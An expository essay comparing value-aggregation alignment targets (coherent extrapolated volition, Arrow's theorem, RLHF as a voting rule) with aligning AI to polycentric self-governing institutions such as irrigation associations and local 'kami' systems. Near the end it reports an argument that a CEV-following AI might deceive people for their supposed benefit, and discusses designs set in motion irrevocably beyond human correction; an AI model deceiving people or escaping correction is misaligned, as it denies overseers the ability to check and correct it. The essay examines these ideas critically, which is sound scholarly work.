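# Aligning AI by strengthening polycentric human institutions instead of aggregating values

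## What it means to align an AI to institutions rather than values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them. It involves two distinct problems. The first is the technical problem of training and checking a system so that it reliably pursues a given aim. The second is deciding what the aim should be. An alignment target is whatever the builders of an AI want it to serve or pursue, and a target can be wrong even when the technique works perfectly. Suppose engineers build a controller for the gates of an irrigation canal and set it to raise the district's total harvest. If the controller learns that aim exactly, and the best soil lies near the head of the canal, the farmers at the far end may lose their water without any malfunction. Conversely, every farmer could accept the target while the controller only appears to pursue it.

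Most work on alignment takes human values or preferences as the target. *Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, describes this as the prevailing view in both research and commercial products. Because people disagree, pluralistic alignment tries to fit AI to the range of values people hold instead of to a single set. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) concludes that once an AI acts for many people with conflicting aims, even a perfectly specified objective cannot align it with all of them. The question of who decides therefore becomes part of the alignment problem, and better training methods do not answer it.

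One approach to aligning AI is aggregation, which means combining many people's values or preferences into one ranking, objective or decision. An AI aligned this way would work out what humanity wants and pursue it as a single objective. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more and had thought longer. An AI aligned to institutions would instead help people govern themselves through many overlapping bodies, some nested within larger ones, and would leave the choice of goals to them.

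An approach can reject aggregation and still align AI to values rather than institutions. *Position* opposes aligning AI to aggregated preferences, arguing that even coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, but it replaces them with a floor of standards, such as accuracy and honesty, derived from what people aspire to on reflection. *Positive Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the institutional approach by proposing that AI be part of institutions and strengthen democratic capacity rather than replace it. The institutional approach is not neutral either, since it rests on the view that people should choose their own ends, which is a value about who decides rather than what they should decide.

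### Rules on a canal

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009 for her studies of shared resources, used "institution" to mean a set of rules that people in a shared situation actually follow and enforce, whether written or not, rather than an organization such as a ministry or a university. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she counted something as a working rule only if most of the people whose conduct it affects know of it and expect others to watch for breaches and punish them.

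Many written rules fail that test. Tang and Ostrom's *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems* relays Nirmal Sengupta's account of Tanrwan, a village in Bihar, India, where farmers already repaired their channels twice a year and patrolled the upper reaches to stop illegal diversions. In 1978 a government agency created a formal irrigation society for them, with bylaws that closely followed a 42-clause official model, but the farmers kept running the canal in ways that had little to do with the bylaws. The agency also required a water rotation that suited neither the terrain nor the soil, and told the farmers to line 3.1 kilometres of channel with brick. The farmers wanted to let the earth settle first, and officials mistook the delay for a lack of cooperation. The farmers ended up cooperating less than they had before the society existed. An AI instructed to support the Tanrwan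 society, and given only the society's paperwork, would have supported the agency's rules over the institution the farmers already had.

Taking orders from whoever speaks for a group is a related mistake. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, distinguishes organisations, which have agents who act in their name, from institutions, which do not act but define how others may act. Obeying the chairman of an irrigation association is therefore different from serving the rules that bind the chairman and everyone else.

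An irrigation canal is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people from using it and the water one farmer takes is unavailable to the others. A weather forecast is just as hard to withhold, but one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Farmers who share a canal have to divide the water and also maintain the canal, and repairs benefit all of them, including those who didn't help. Elinor Ostrom observed that people who think the sharing is unfair become less willing to help with the upkeep. She chose to study small common-pool resources because self-organisation is easier to observe there than in many other settings. That was a sensible choice for research, but her findings may not carry over to AI design, since much of what a powerful AI would affect, such as schooling or public speech, has a different structure.

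She sorted the rules that govern such a resource into three levels.

Operational rules govern day-to-day conduct: who opens which gate and when, who clears the silt, what a water thief pays. Of 37 irrigation cases whose water-sharing rules Tang and Ostrom compared, 22 used fixed time slots alone. This rule needs little supervision, because each farmer turns up when his slot begins, but it works badly when the flow is erratic. On the Dhabi Minor watercourse, part of a government-run system, a farmer's slot could fall when the wider system was scheduled to send no water.

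Collective-choice rules determine who may change the operational rules, and how. For example, they would govern a vote by all the irrigators, before the dry season, on whether to shorten the slots. At a deeper level, constitutional rules determine who belongs to the group and how it makes its collective-choice rules, such as whether tenants count or only landowners, and whether the association or a ministry decides how the voting works. Deeper rules are usually harder to change, which keeps people's expectations of one another steady.

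The levels matter because help at one level can do damage at another. Tang and Ostrom distinguished managing an irrigation system, which means making decisions within the rules, from governing it, which includes making the rules, and they argued that a share in management is not enough. Projects that treated participation as supplying labour and following other people's rules had often disappointed their sponsors. An AI could repeat a gentler form of this mistake if it asked every farmer what he wanted and computed a schedule that pleased more of them than any they had devised, but gave them no say over how schedules are made. Elinor Ostrom described people without the authority to change their rules as stuck in a "single-tier world", where the structure of their problems is given to them. An AI aligned to institutions would have to protect the farmers' power to change the rules, even in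 a year when its own schedule would have produced more grain. People who find that loss of grain unacceptable have a real reason to prefer a different alignment target.

An institution's working rules may or may not be efficient or fair, as Elinor Ostrom noted, and McGinnis warns that governance can amount to domination when the powerful bind others by rules that they do not apply to themselves. The proposal would therefore have an AI support self-governing institutions, whose members make, enforce and can change their own rules.

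### Many centres of decision

Even a well-run canal association cannot represent the village downstream. Vincent Ostrom, Elinor's husband and collaborator, examined how separate bodies might deal with one another in a 1961 article on American cities with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, reprinted in Vincent Ostrom (1991), *The Meaning of American Federalism*. Reformers of the time thought the many cities, counties and special districts in a single metropolitan area were chaotic, and wanted to merge them into one government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called such an area polycentric, meaning that it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Vincent Ostrom later traced the word to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. They added that whether the centres really work independently or make up an interdependent system is an empirical question in each case.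 The centres form a system to the extent that they take account of one another when they compete, make contracts and joint undertakings, or have some means of settling their conflicts.

Their examples from Southern California support different conclusions. The city of Lakewood, which incorporated in 1954, bought its services under contract. Los Angeles County sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, so a small town could decide how much policing it wanted without running a force. Pasadena's smog was harder to manage. Smog is a spillover, an effect of one group's decision on people outside the group. No city's boundaries contained all the air that mattered, so the region set up county pollution districts, and when the counties also proved too small, the state took a growing role. Cities and other suppliers that pumped from the same underground basins took their disputes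 to the state courts. The authors declined to say in advance whether a polycentric arrangement or a single government would do better.

Eleven years later Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, conceded that the article had neglected an essential point, which is that independent bodies can adjust to one another only within a general system of enforceable rules. Aligica (2026), in *Federalism from What Goes Wrong*, a restatement of Ostrom's ideas, grants that multiple jurisdictions can also produce evasion, duplication and rivalry. Some definitions leave out this possibility. McGinnis counts social order and efficiencies of scale among the marks of a polycentric system, though he presents this as an ideal that practice never fully reaches. The 1961 definition is safer for judging an alignment target, because a definition that already includes good results cannot be used to test whether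 many centres produce them.

In a polycentric system, several centres hold authority of their own, and none has the final say over making, enforcing and altering the law. A ministry that hands control of canal schedules to its district offices has only decentralised, because it can take that power back. Similarly, a single AI system with a copy in every village would be decentralised but not polycentric if each copy deferred to the villagers only until the central operator overruled it.

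A polycentric system is also not simply a free market. Vincent Ostrom rejected critics' reading of the 1961 article as a market model. He expected markets of individual buyers to fail at supplying public goods, and he argued that courts and constitutions can be polycentric too. Lakewood could choose among service providers, but its residents decided together what to buy. *Positive Alignment* includes a proposal much closer to a market, in which a parent might buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity instead of accepting the developer's default. This gives the parent a choice of products, but no shared rules that she and her neighbours can amend.

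A federation in the textbook sense has two levels of government over the same people, each with its own area of authority. Polycentric systems can include that arrangement, but they also contain special-purpose bodies whose borders cut across those levels, such as California's mosquito-abatement districts. McGinnis (2020) points out in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* that ordinary accounts of federalism tend to leave these bodies out. Vincent Ostrom, however, used "federalism" so broadly that in his later work it means almost the same thing as polycentricity.

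### Who does the aggregating

Self-governing groups aggregate all the time, for example by voting, so aggregation and self-government should not be treated as opposites. Elinor Ostrom's definition of an institution includes "aggregation rules", which McGinnis's guide describes as the rules that turn participants' actions into an outcome. According to the guide, where no such rule exists, everyone acts separately and physical processes do the aggregating. On a canal, for example, water runs downhill and the farmer farthest upstream takes as much as he likes.

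The two targets differ in where preferences are aggregated, who controls the process, and whether anyone can undo it. When irrigators vote to shorten the slots, they can see the tally, they know who called the meeting, and they can reverse the decision next year. If an AI combines the preferences of all humanity into one objective, this happens inside the system or in its builders' offices, and a farmer who thinks the result is wrong about canals has no meeting where he can challenge it.

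Defenders of aggregation can reply that builders could keep a global objective open to revision. They can also point out that the largest landowners may control a local vote in practice, and that such a vote can approve pumping that permanently ruins an aquifer. Local votes also leave out some of the people they affect. The 1961 article describes a city that discharges its sewage downstream of its own boundary, where the people who receive it may have no voice. A wider tally would at least count them. The institutional target is attractive only if wider bodies catch the problems local ones miss, and if people can reverse decisions in practice as well as on paper.

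The phrase "polycentric AI governance" usually refers to many bodies regulating AI. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) uses "polycentric" for oversight shared among developers, deploying organisations, regulators and the public. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) uses it for treaties and standards bodies, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites Elinor Ostrom's work on water and fisheries in support of networked regulation across borders. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents themselves, proposing boundaries, rules and feedback loops to keep them in order. All four are about how to govern AI, which is a separate question from what the AI should serve. Such arrangements may be worth having whatever an AI's target is, but fifty regulators could still license a system that pursues one aggregated objective for everybody.

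A designer who wanted to build an AI on the institutional answer would have to work through five steps in order. The designer would first choose the target, because it determines what counts as success. The second step is to learn what makes self-governing institutions last, usually starting with the eight design principles that Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lived resource institutions. The designer would then turn those findings into requirements for what an AI may do on the canal at each level of rules and what it must leave to the farmers. The fourth step is to look for ways an AI that met every requirement could still weaken the association. Finally, the designer would run trials to test whether farmers with the AI govern their canal better than farmers without it.

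## How extrapolating and aggregating human values would work

Coherent extrapolated volition starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, guessing that it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knew this and gave him box A would be doing what he asked but not helping him get what he wants.

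In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. A reading of Fred's mind shows that he is acting from hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. An AI following his proposal would therefore correct for more than missing facts, predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The last condition accounts for how people shape one another's views, which predicting each person's conclusions separately would miss.

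Yudkowsky called the procedure that derives a volition from a mind a "dynamic", and he proposed three rough measures of how far to trust its results. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30 percent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he had it but complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. He would readily agree to a short-distance wish, would need long education and argument to see the point of a medium-distance one, and would not understand a long-distance one.

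The AI would then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people's volitions. It would give more weight to wishes that people hold strongly, clearly and from settled conviction, so the majority would not always win. In Yudkowsky's example, a minor, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 percent. Similarly, if most farmers mildly preferred a straighter canal, the few whose houses stood in its path could still prevail.

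The AI would also need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If spread and muddle were too high, the AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, so that any failure would be visible and safe.

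### What the proposal was for

Yudkowsky wanted to allow for moral growth. People once accepted slavery as normal, and he assumed that wiser descendants would judge some present-day practice just as harshly. A fixed list of today's moral principles would preserve any such mistake. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea on the alignment reference site Arbital, imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and asks what they could have done instead that would not have ruined the future for everyone after them.

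He also wanted to deny the programmers any special say. To find a fair rule, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to spoil the future. Neither side would adopt the other's values, but each might advise the other to extrapolate everyone's volition. He hoped that such a rule would give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. Under the proposal, if people's extrapolated volitions rejected the whole arrangement, the AI would replace itself with something else they wanted or shut down.

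CEV is only a starting point, which Yudkowsky called an "initial dynamic". Its task is to work out what system humanity would want, and the result could be a constitution, a legislative procedure, a different AI or no AI. It could also be a set of self-governing institutions like those Elinor Ostrom studied, but their authority would come from a prediction about idealised people rather than from a choice by the people who have to live under the rules.

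While writing the paper, Yudkowsky moved the rules about coherence and influence out of the initial dynamic and reclassified them as features of a pleasant world, which humanity might or might not choose. He reasoned that if people must compromise to change the starting rules, they can hardly ever remove the requirement to compromise. He still held that an AI must never force an answer where none exists. But the rules he moved include the protection for strongly felt minority views and the extra caution about taking action. These would return to the initial dynamic only if they did not slow its revision, so readers drawn to CEV by these safeguards cannot assume the finished system would include them.

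Arbital adds that CEV is far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. It recommends that the first such system carry out a limited task, and says a project's members could agree in advance on CEV as the aim of their second.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Most existing methods combine people's current preferences without extrapolating them. Even this can fail with three people and three options. Suppose three farmers can afford only one project on their canal: a brick lining, a new gate or a guard.

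| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer 1 | Lining | Gate | Guard |
| Farmer 2 | Gate | Guard | Lining |
| Farmer 3 | Guard | Lining | Gate |

Farmers 1 and 3 prefer the lining to the gate, farmers 1 and 2 prefer the gate to the guard, and farmers 2 and 3 prefer the guard to the lining. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each farmer's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

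The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure would do better. He considered procedures that turn individual rankings into one collective ranking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard form:

- The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle (social ordering).
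- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees (weak Pareto).
- There is no individual whose strict preferences the collective ranking must always follow (non-dictatorship).
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no procedure meets all five conditions.

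The last condition is the least obvious, and the Borda count breaks it. Each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Suppose three farmers rank lining, gate, guard, and two others rank gate, guard, lining. The gate beats the lining by seven points to six. If those two farmers now move the guard to last place, the lining beats the gate by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

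Some theorists conclude from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an illusion, and others reply that nobody should demand all five conditions at once. The theorem matters most for a plan to give an AI humanity's ranking of outcomes as its objective, because that ranking may not exist. A canal association needs only a decision it can revisit, but it still faces cycles, which give power to whoever sets the agenda. In the three-farmer example, a chairman who wants the guard can call a vote between the lining and the gate first, then one between the winner and the guard.

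Arrow's procedures use only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. He thought "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another, because there is no common unit for measuring how badly one farmer must need water to outweigh three who would merely like some. The economist Amartya Sen extended the framework to include measures of utility and comparisons between people. This makes it possible to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but someone must then decide how one person's satisfaction compares with another's.

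CEV has this problem too, since a strong preference held by 10 percent of people can counter a weak one held by 60 percent only if the AI can compare their strengths. Arbital mentions a possible substitute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", where each participant has limited influence and uses more of it on the decisions that matter most to them. In the original model, negotiations started from a lottery that gave each participant a chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that if 1 percent of people sincerely wanted to create hell for everyone else, they could extract huge concessions in return for not doing it. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject that starting point.

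### Language model training as a voting rule

AI developers already combine many people's preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers an answer with score r to one with score s is 1/(1 + e^(s − r)). Because each answer has only one score, the method treats disagreement between raters as noise around a shared opinion.

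When raters really disagree, fitting the scores works as a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. An answer does well if it would usually beat a randomly chosen rival, which favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Many developers first replace each set of conflicting judgments with the majority's choice. This seemingly technical step changes the voting rule to one that ranks answers by how many rivals they beat.

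The method also inherits the Borda count's sensitivity to the list of options. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and adding near-duplicates can change the scores of the other answers. A real reward model also cannot set each score separately, because its parameters affect all the scores at once. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, though the proof does not show how common such cases are. Giving a model a written "constitution" of principles still requires aggregation, since somebody has to combine people's views about which principles to include.

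Condorcet's cycles also appear here. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle somewhere in the raters' preferences approaches one as their number grows. A cycle among unpopular answers may do little harm, because one answer can still beat all the others. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when the leading answers form a cycle, the winner under RLHF can depend on which pairs the developers happened to collect. One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, keeps the disagreement instead of forcing it into a ranking. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. For the three farmers, this would mean giving each project a one-in-three chance.

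Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much users lose when developers train a model for a "mythical user" who stands in for all of them. They compared the trained model with the best one developers could build if they knew how much each user valued each answer. A training method's distortion is the average benefit users get from the best model divided by the average benefit they get from the trained one, in the worst case, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

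The results depend on a number β, which is higher when people more reliably choose the answer they value more. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than (β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1). When β is 5, a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one more than 99 percent of the time, and the formula gives about 2.5, so in the worst case users get only about 40 percent of the benefit they could have had. More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because someone who cares slightly and someone who cares enormously both choose the same answer nearly every time, so their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer it.

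Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. Gölz and colleagues found that for large β the worst case under RLHF is at least about twice as bad. It can get exponentially worse as β grows if developers require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers the original model tends to give. Without that mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee. Disagreement among users therefore does not usually make RLHF fail, though some loss is unavoidable when people supply only comparisons.

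Another response is to give different users different answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that if 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful qualifications, a single model will be direct with everybody. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that adjusts answers to the groups a user belongs to and extends the best general guarantee to every group at once, even when groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are far better than the theoretical worst case, which suggests that ordinary disagreements about taste may leave users only slightly worse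 off.

Personalisation removes the need for a joint decision only where one person's choice leaves other people's options alone, as when people choose their coffee. Farmers who share a canal cannot each set their own water schedule, and self-governing institutions exist largely for cases like this.

### Objections to extrapolation

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three problems: choosing a target, finding out what people want, and keeping up as their wants change. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on prediction for all three, and most objections to it concern either the prediction or the people who set it up.

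Many critics doubt that people would agree even after long reflection. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the assumption that rational argument would lead religious fundamentalists and an atheist to a single shared volition. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) denies that there is one coherent set of human values to discover, and *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda example requires less agreement than these critics suppose, because the two sides agree on a procedure but expect different results from it. He expected some convergence because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, and because people who wish everyone well reinforce one another while mutual hatreds cancel out. But he accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing in common.

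Yudkowsky later clarified, in a remark reproduced on LessWrong, that "coherent" means an AI should act only on the parts of people's volitions that agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone wants an AI not to kill them but people differ about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the killing and not intervene over the toppings. This answers the objection but narrows the proposal. Farmers most need decisions on questions such as who goes short in a drought, where CEV would be least likely to find agreement. Arbital adds that if volitions failed to cohere on anything, the designers had probably defined extrapolation badly, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the idea.

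The definition of extrapolation also matters because it may determine the result. Fred might reach one view if the AI imagined him studying philosophy before he met his enemies, and another if he met them first. Yudkowsky conceded that different starting procedures might lead to different stable outcomes, each best by its own standard, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". To limit the damage, he proposed letting programmers search only a few plausible definitions, and only for coherence, not for results they liked. They could start again if the outcome was unacceptable, but he would allow no more than three tries.

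Arbital defends agreement on a procedure by comparing it to science, where two researchers who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree to settle the question by experiment. The comparison holds if all reasonable methods of extrapolation give the same result, as sound measurements of an electron do. If their results differ, there is no fact to discover, and whoever chooses the procedure partly chooses the outcome. Limiting the number of tries does little to prevent this, because each try already involves many choices about how to model a mind.

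Somebody must also decide whose volitions count. CEV includes every living human and weights them equally. Animals and the dead would be protected only if living people, on reflection, wanted to protect them. Arbital acknowledges that the same argument would let the project's sponsors extrapolate only themselves and trust their extrapolated selves to look after everybody else. It therefore relies more on a practical reason, which is that living people make up the current political process and can object or withdraw their support, so counting all of them is a simple rule they might agree on. A reader commenting on the page listed other defensible rules, such as counting everyone who has ever lived or weighting people by their present influence, and doubted that any was obvious enough to prevent a conflict. Ordinary preference training has a version of this problem. *Hidden Consensus* (2026)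 cites work by Ali and colleagues showing that the raters' demographics and the way developers handle disagreements among them can change how a model behaves.

Counting everyone could also go wrong if most people turn out to be selfish. In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted that 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He refused to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. Arbital suggests a safeguard in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, can veto humanity's. The veto might prevent an atrocity, but it also gives the builders a privilege that CEV was supposed to deny them.

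The output of CEV would be hard to check because it is a prediction about idealised people who do not exist. Looking at the future it leads to might not help, because people can recoil from real improvements. An American from 1800 would have been horrified by some of those made in the next two centuries. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But Arbital notes that ancient Greeks who looked might reject a good future because it lacked glorious deaths, while those who refused on principle to look might miss an error that destroyed the world.

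*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes minimum standards for AI, such as accuracy and honesty. It argues that people can check these standards against outside evidence today, but cannot check the output of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in the same way.

 

Beyond the problem of verification, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* argues that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception. The people it deceived would have difficulty finding out.

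Yudkowsky was wary of such claims from humans. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested, because people extrapolate unreliably and like to meddle in one another's lives. He thought an AI called for different precautions, and he would not have trusted one until it had shown that it worked. But he also expected the programmers to eventually set it in motion irrevocably. After that, the AI would change course if it predicted that people would regret the outcome. People would depend on that prediction being right, whereas farmers who try a new water schedule for a season can see for themselves who got too little water.

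Finally, people might lose the habit of deciding for themselves. Samantha Atkins, an early reader, asked Yudkowsky why humanity should accept a solution from outside instead of becoming able to handle its own problems. He replied that CEV would give people breathing space to grow up. He guessed that they would want it to provide emergency help and leave the rest of their future to them, perhaps with a small set of background rules that anyone could learn. He also thought the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, so that they would develop their own philosophies instead of asking it for answers.

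That silence would protect independent thought but also make the AI's decisions harder to challenge. An irrigator who loses a vote can ask the others for their reasons and try to change their minds before the next vote. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to replace CEV once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. The AI would judge when that had happened, since only it could compare the two.

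## The proposal that AI should support self-governing institutions

Several proposals would build AI to help people govern themselves from the start, with their present disagreements, instead of making them wait until an AI judges them ready.

### Living with disagreement

*Societal and technological progress*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, makes the most general case. It rejects what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. Accepting the postulate gives the geometry of a flat plane, replacing it gives the geometry of curved surfaces, and each geometry is consistent. They suspect that researchers could likewise build a theory of AI safety with or without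 assuming convergence. They admit that any choice of axioms feels somewhat arbitrary, and they would leave the question of whether humanity is converging to empirical research.

They think the evidence so far is against it, because many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This is a fair reason to doubt quick agreement, but nobody has observed people with the knowledge that Yudkowsky's extrapolation would give them. The institutional approach does not depend on the axiom being false. If people would eventually agree, self-governing groups could reach that agreement on their own, and the main loss would be time. But an AI looking for a single answer would have to favour somebody's if people would never agree. The delay could still be terrible for some people, as it was for those who remained enslaved while institutions slowly changed.

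On this view, a divided society holds together through its means of handling conflict, such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. People obey a ruling they dislike because they accept the judge's authority, fear the police, benefit from the system or are simply used to it. Leibo and colleagues therefore want AI research to ask how people can live together instead of which values they share. But fear and habit would also keep the peace on a canal that one landlord controls. An AI designed only to maintain stability would allow this, so its target has to include who makes the rules as well as whether people follow them.

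The paper offers four design principles. Contextual grounding means giving an AI the background a person would have, such as the region, people's roles and the local holidays, which requires personal data and therefore strong privacy rules. Community customization lets each community shape the norms of the AI it uses, within limits set by the wider society. Under continual adaptation, the AI keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release. Polycentric governance divides decisions about the AI's behaviour among users, developers, platforms and regulators. All four concern how an AI should behave and who decides. They would give the farmers an assistant that follows local norms, but they don't cover whether it should help the farmers change their water rules. Elsewhere the paper calls for stronger institutions, with monitoring and sanctions, so that no person, company or AI can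 dominate the rest.

Leibo and colleagues also do not assume that communities will come to agree on factual questions, since they differ over what counts as good evidence. A designer can leave out this part of the argument. Farmers may never agree on fair shares of water, but a gauge can show how much passed the gate, and an irrigation association that could not agree on that amount would struggle to enforce any rule.

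### Local stewards

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister (not the Tang who studied irrigation with Elinor Ostrom), offers a more concrete design in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, the text of a 2025 talk at Google DeepMind. Tang proposes many local AI systems modelled on the kami of Japanese Shinto, the spirits of particular places. A river's guardian does not seek to manage the forest. Tang does not expect software to stay within such bounds by nature, and would add four limits. Resource caps would restrict what a system could spend or compute. Sunset timers would end its operation on a fixed date. Non-expansion pacts would bar it from extending its own reach, and any wider task would need new democratic authority. A kami for the canal might run until the end of the season on a fixed budget, and could not start managing the village's grain market unless the villagers voted for it.

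The kami would share rules for dealing with one another and leave each problem to the most local kami able to solve it. Tang and a commenter who writes as plex disagree about whether the kami's limits would survive competition from AI systems without such limits, and they discussed this in archive.tw's *Conversation with plex* (2025).

Tang accepts that people may sometimes get worse decisions this way. If AI made every decision, people would lose the ability to govern themselves even if the decisions were good, which Tang compares to sending robots to the gym to exercise for us. Tang applies this principle even to medicine. One kami might simulate how proteins fold and another might help laboratories share what they know, but none would have the open-ended goal of curing cancer. Tang expects cures to come from collaboration among researchers. If they came later than a single powerful system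 could have delivered them, the delay would harm patients, and Tang does not estimate how long it might be.

Taiwan's response to fake investment advertisements shows how AI can assist a decision without making it. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen citizens, asking what to do about the scams, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. It then brought together 447 people who matched the population by age, education, region and occupation. They met online in 44 groups of about ten, where AI assistants transcribed the discussion, helped facilitate it and combined the proposals. One proposal was to make platforms liable for victims' full losses. The final package won more than 85 percent support across party lines, and parliament passed amendments within months. Tang's AI Frontiers essay *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) reports that the scam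 advertisements had gone by 2025.

The citizens supplied the judgment and the legislature kept its authority, as the institutional approach requires. But there was no comparable assembly without AI, so we can't tell how much the software contributed. It was also a single national assembly on one subject. Unlike farmers who share a canal, its members did not have to enforce the rules they proposed or live with one another afterwards.

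*Positive Alignment* relies more on choice among AI systems. Communities would write their norms into add-ons for a general model, and a dissatisfied group could "fork and exit" by copying the add-on, changing it and using its own version. This works for software because two groups can run different versions side by side, but farmers at the tail of a canal cannot copy the canal. archive.tw's *Platform Originals* (2026), the record of an event with Tang, has a longer list of what communities should be able to do with AI and the institutions around it: understand, question, modify, repair and exit. People who share a resource they cannot leave depend on the first four.

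### Blended values and thick values

Other proposals give people a larger part in working out their values but still give the result to an AI as its goal. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, propose coherent blended volition. They describe a blend as a new whole that keeps the most important elements of several views instead of averaging them. It succeeds only if each party agrees that it contains enough of what matters to them. Their example is South Africa's search for a peaceful way out of apartheid. People would do the extrapolating themselves, rather than leaving it to a specialised program as in CEV, through long discussions with others who see the world very differently, perhaps with an AI as moderator.

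Requiring each party's agreement protects minorities but also gives every party a veto. Goertzel and Pitt do not explain what should happen if a party refuses to agree. They also want a blend of values for all humanity, in time to shape the goals of the first very powerful AI systems. Their proposal therefore changes who combines the values but still produces a single objective.

Tang has adopted the idea on a smaller scale. In a published remark, Tang says that extrapolating people's preferences "will only diverge", and describes blending as a search for ways to live and let live that seem obvious to the people in one place. Neither Tang's prediction that preferences will diverge nor Yudkowsky's hope that they will converge has been proven. The smaller scale is the more useful change, because if a blend failed in one place, other places could still try something else.

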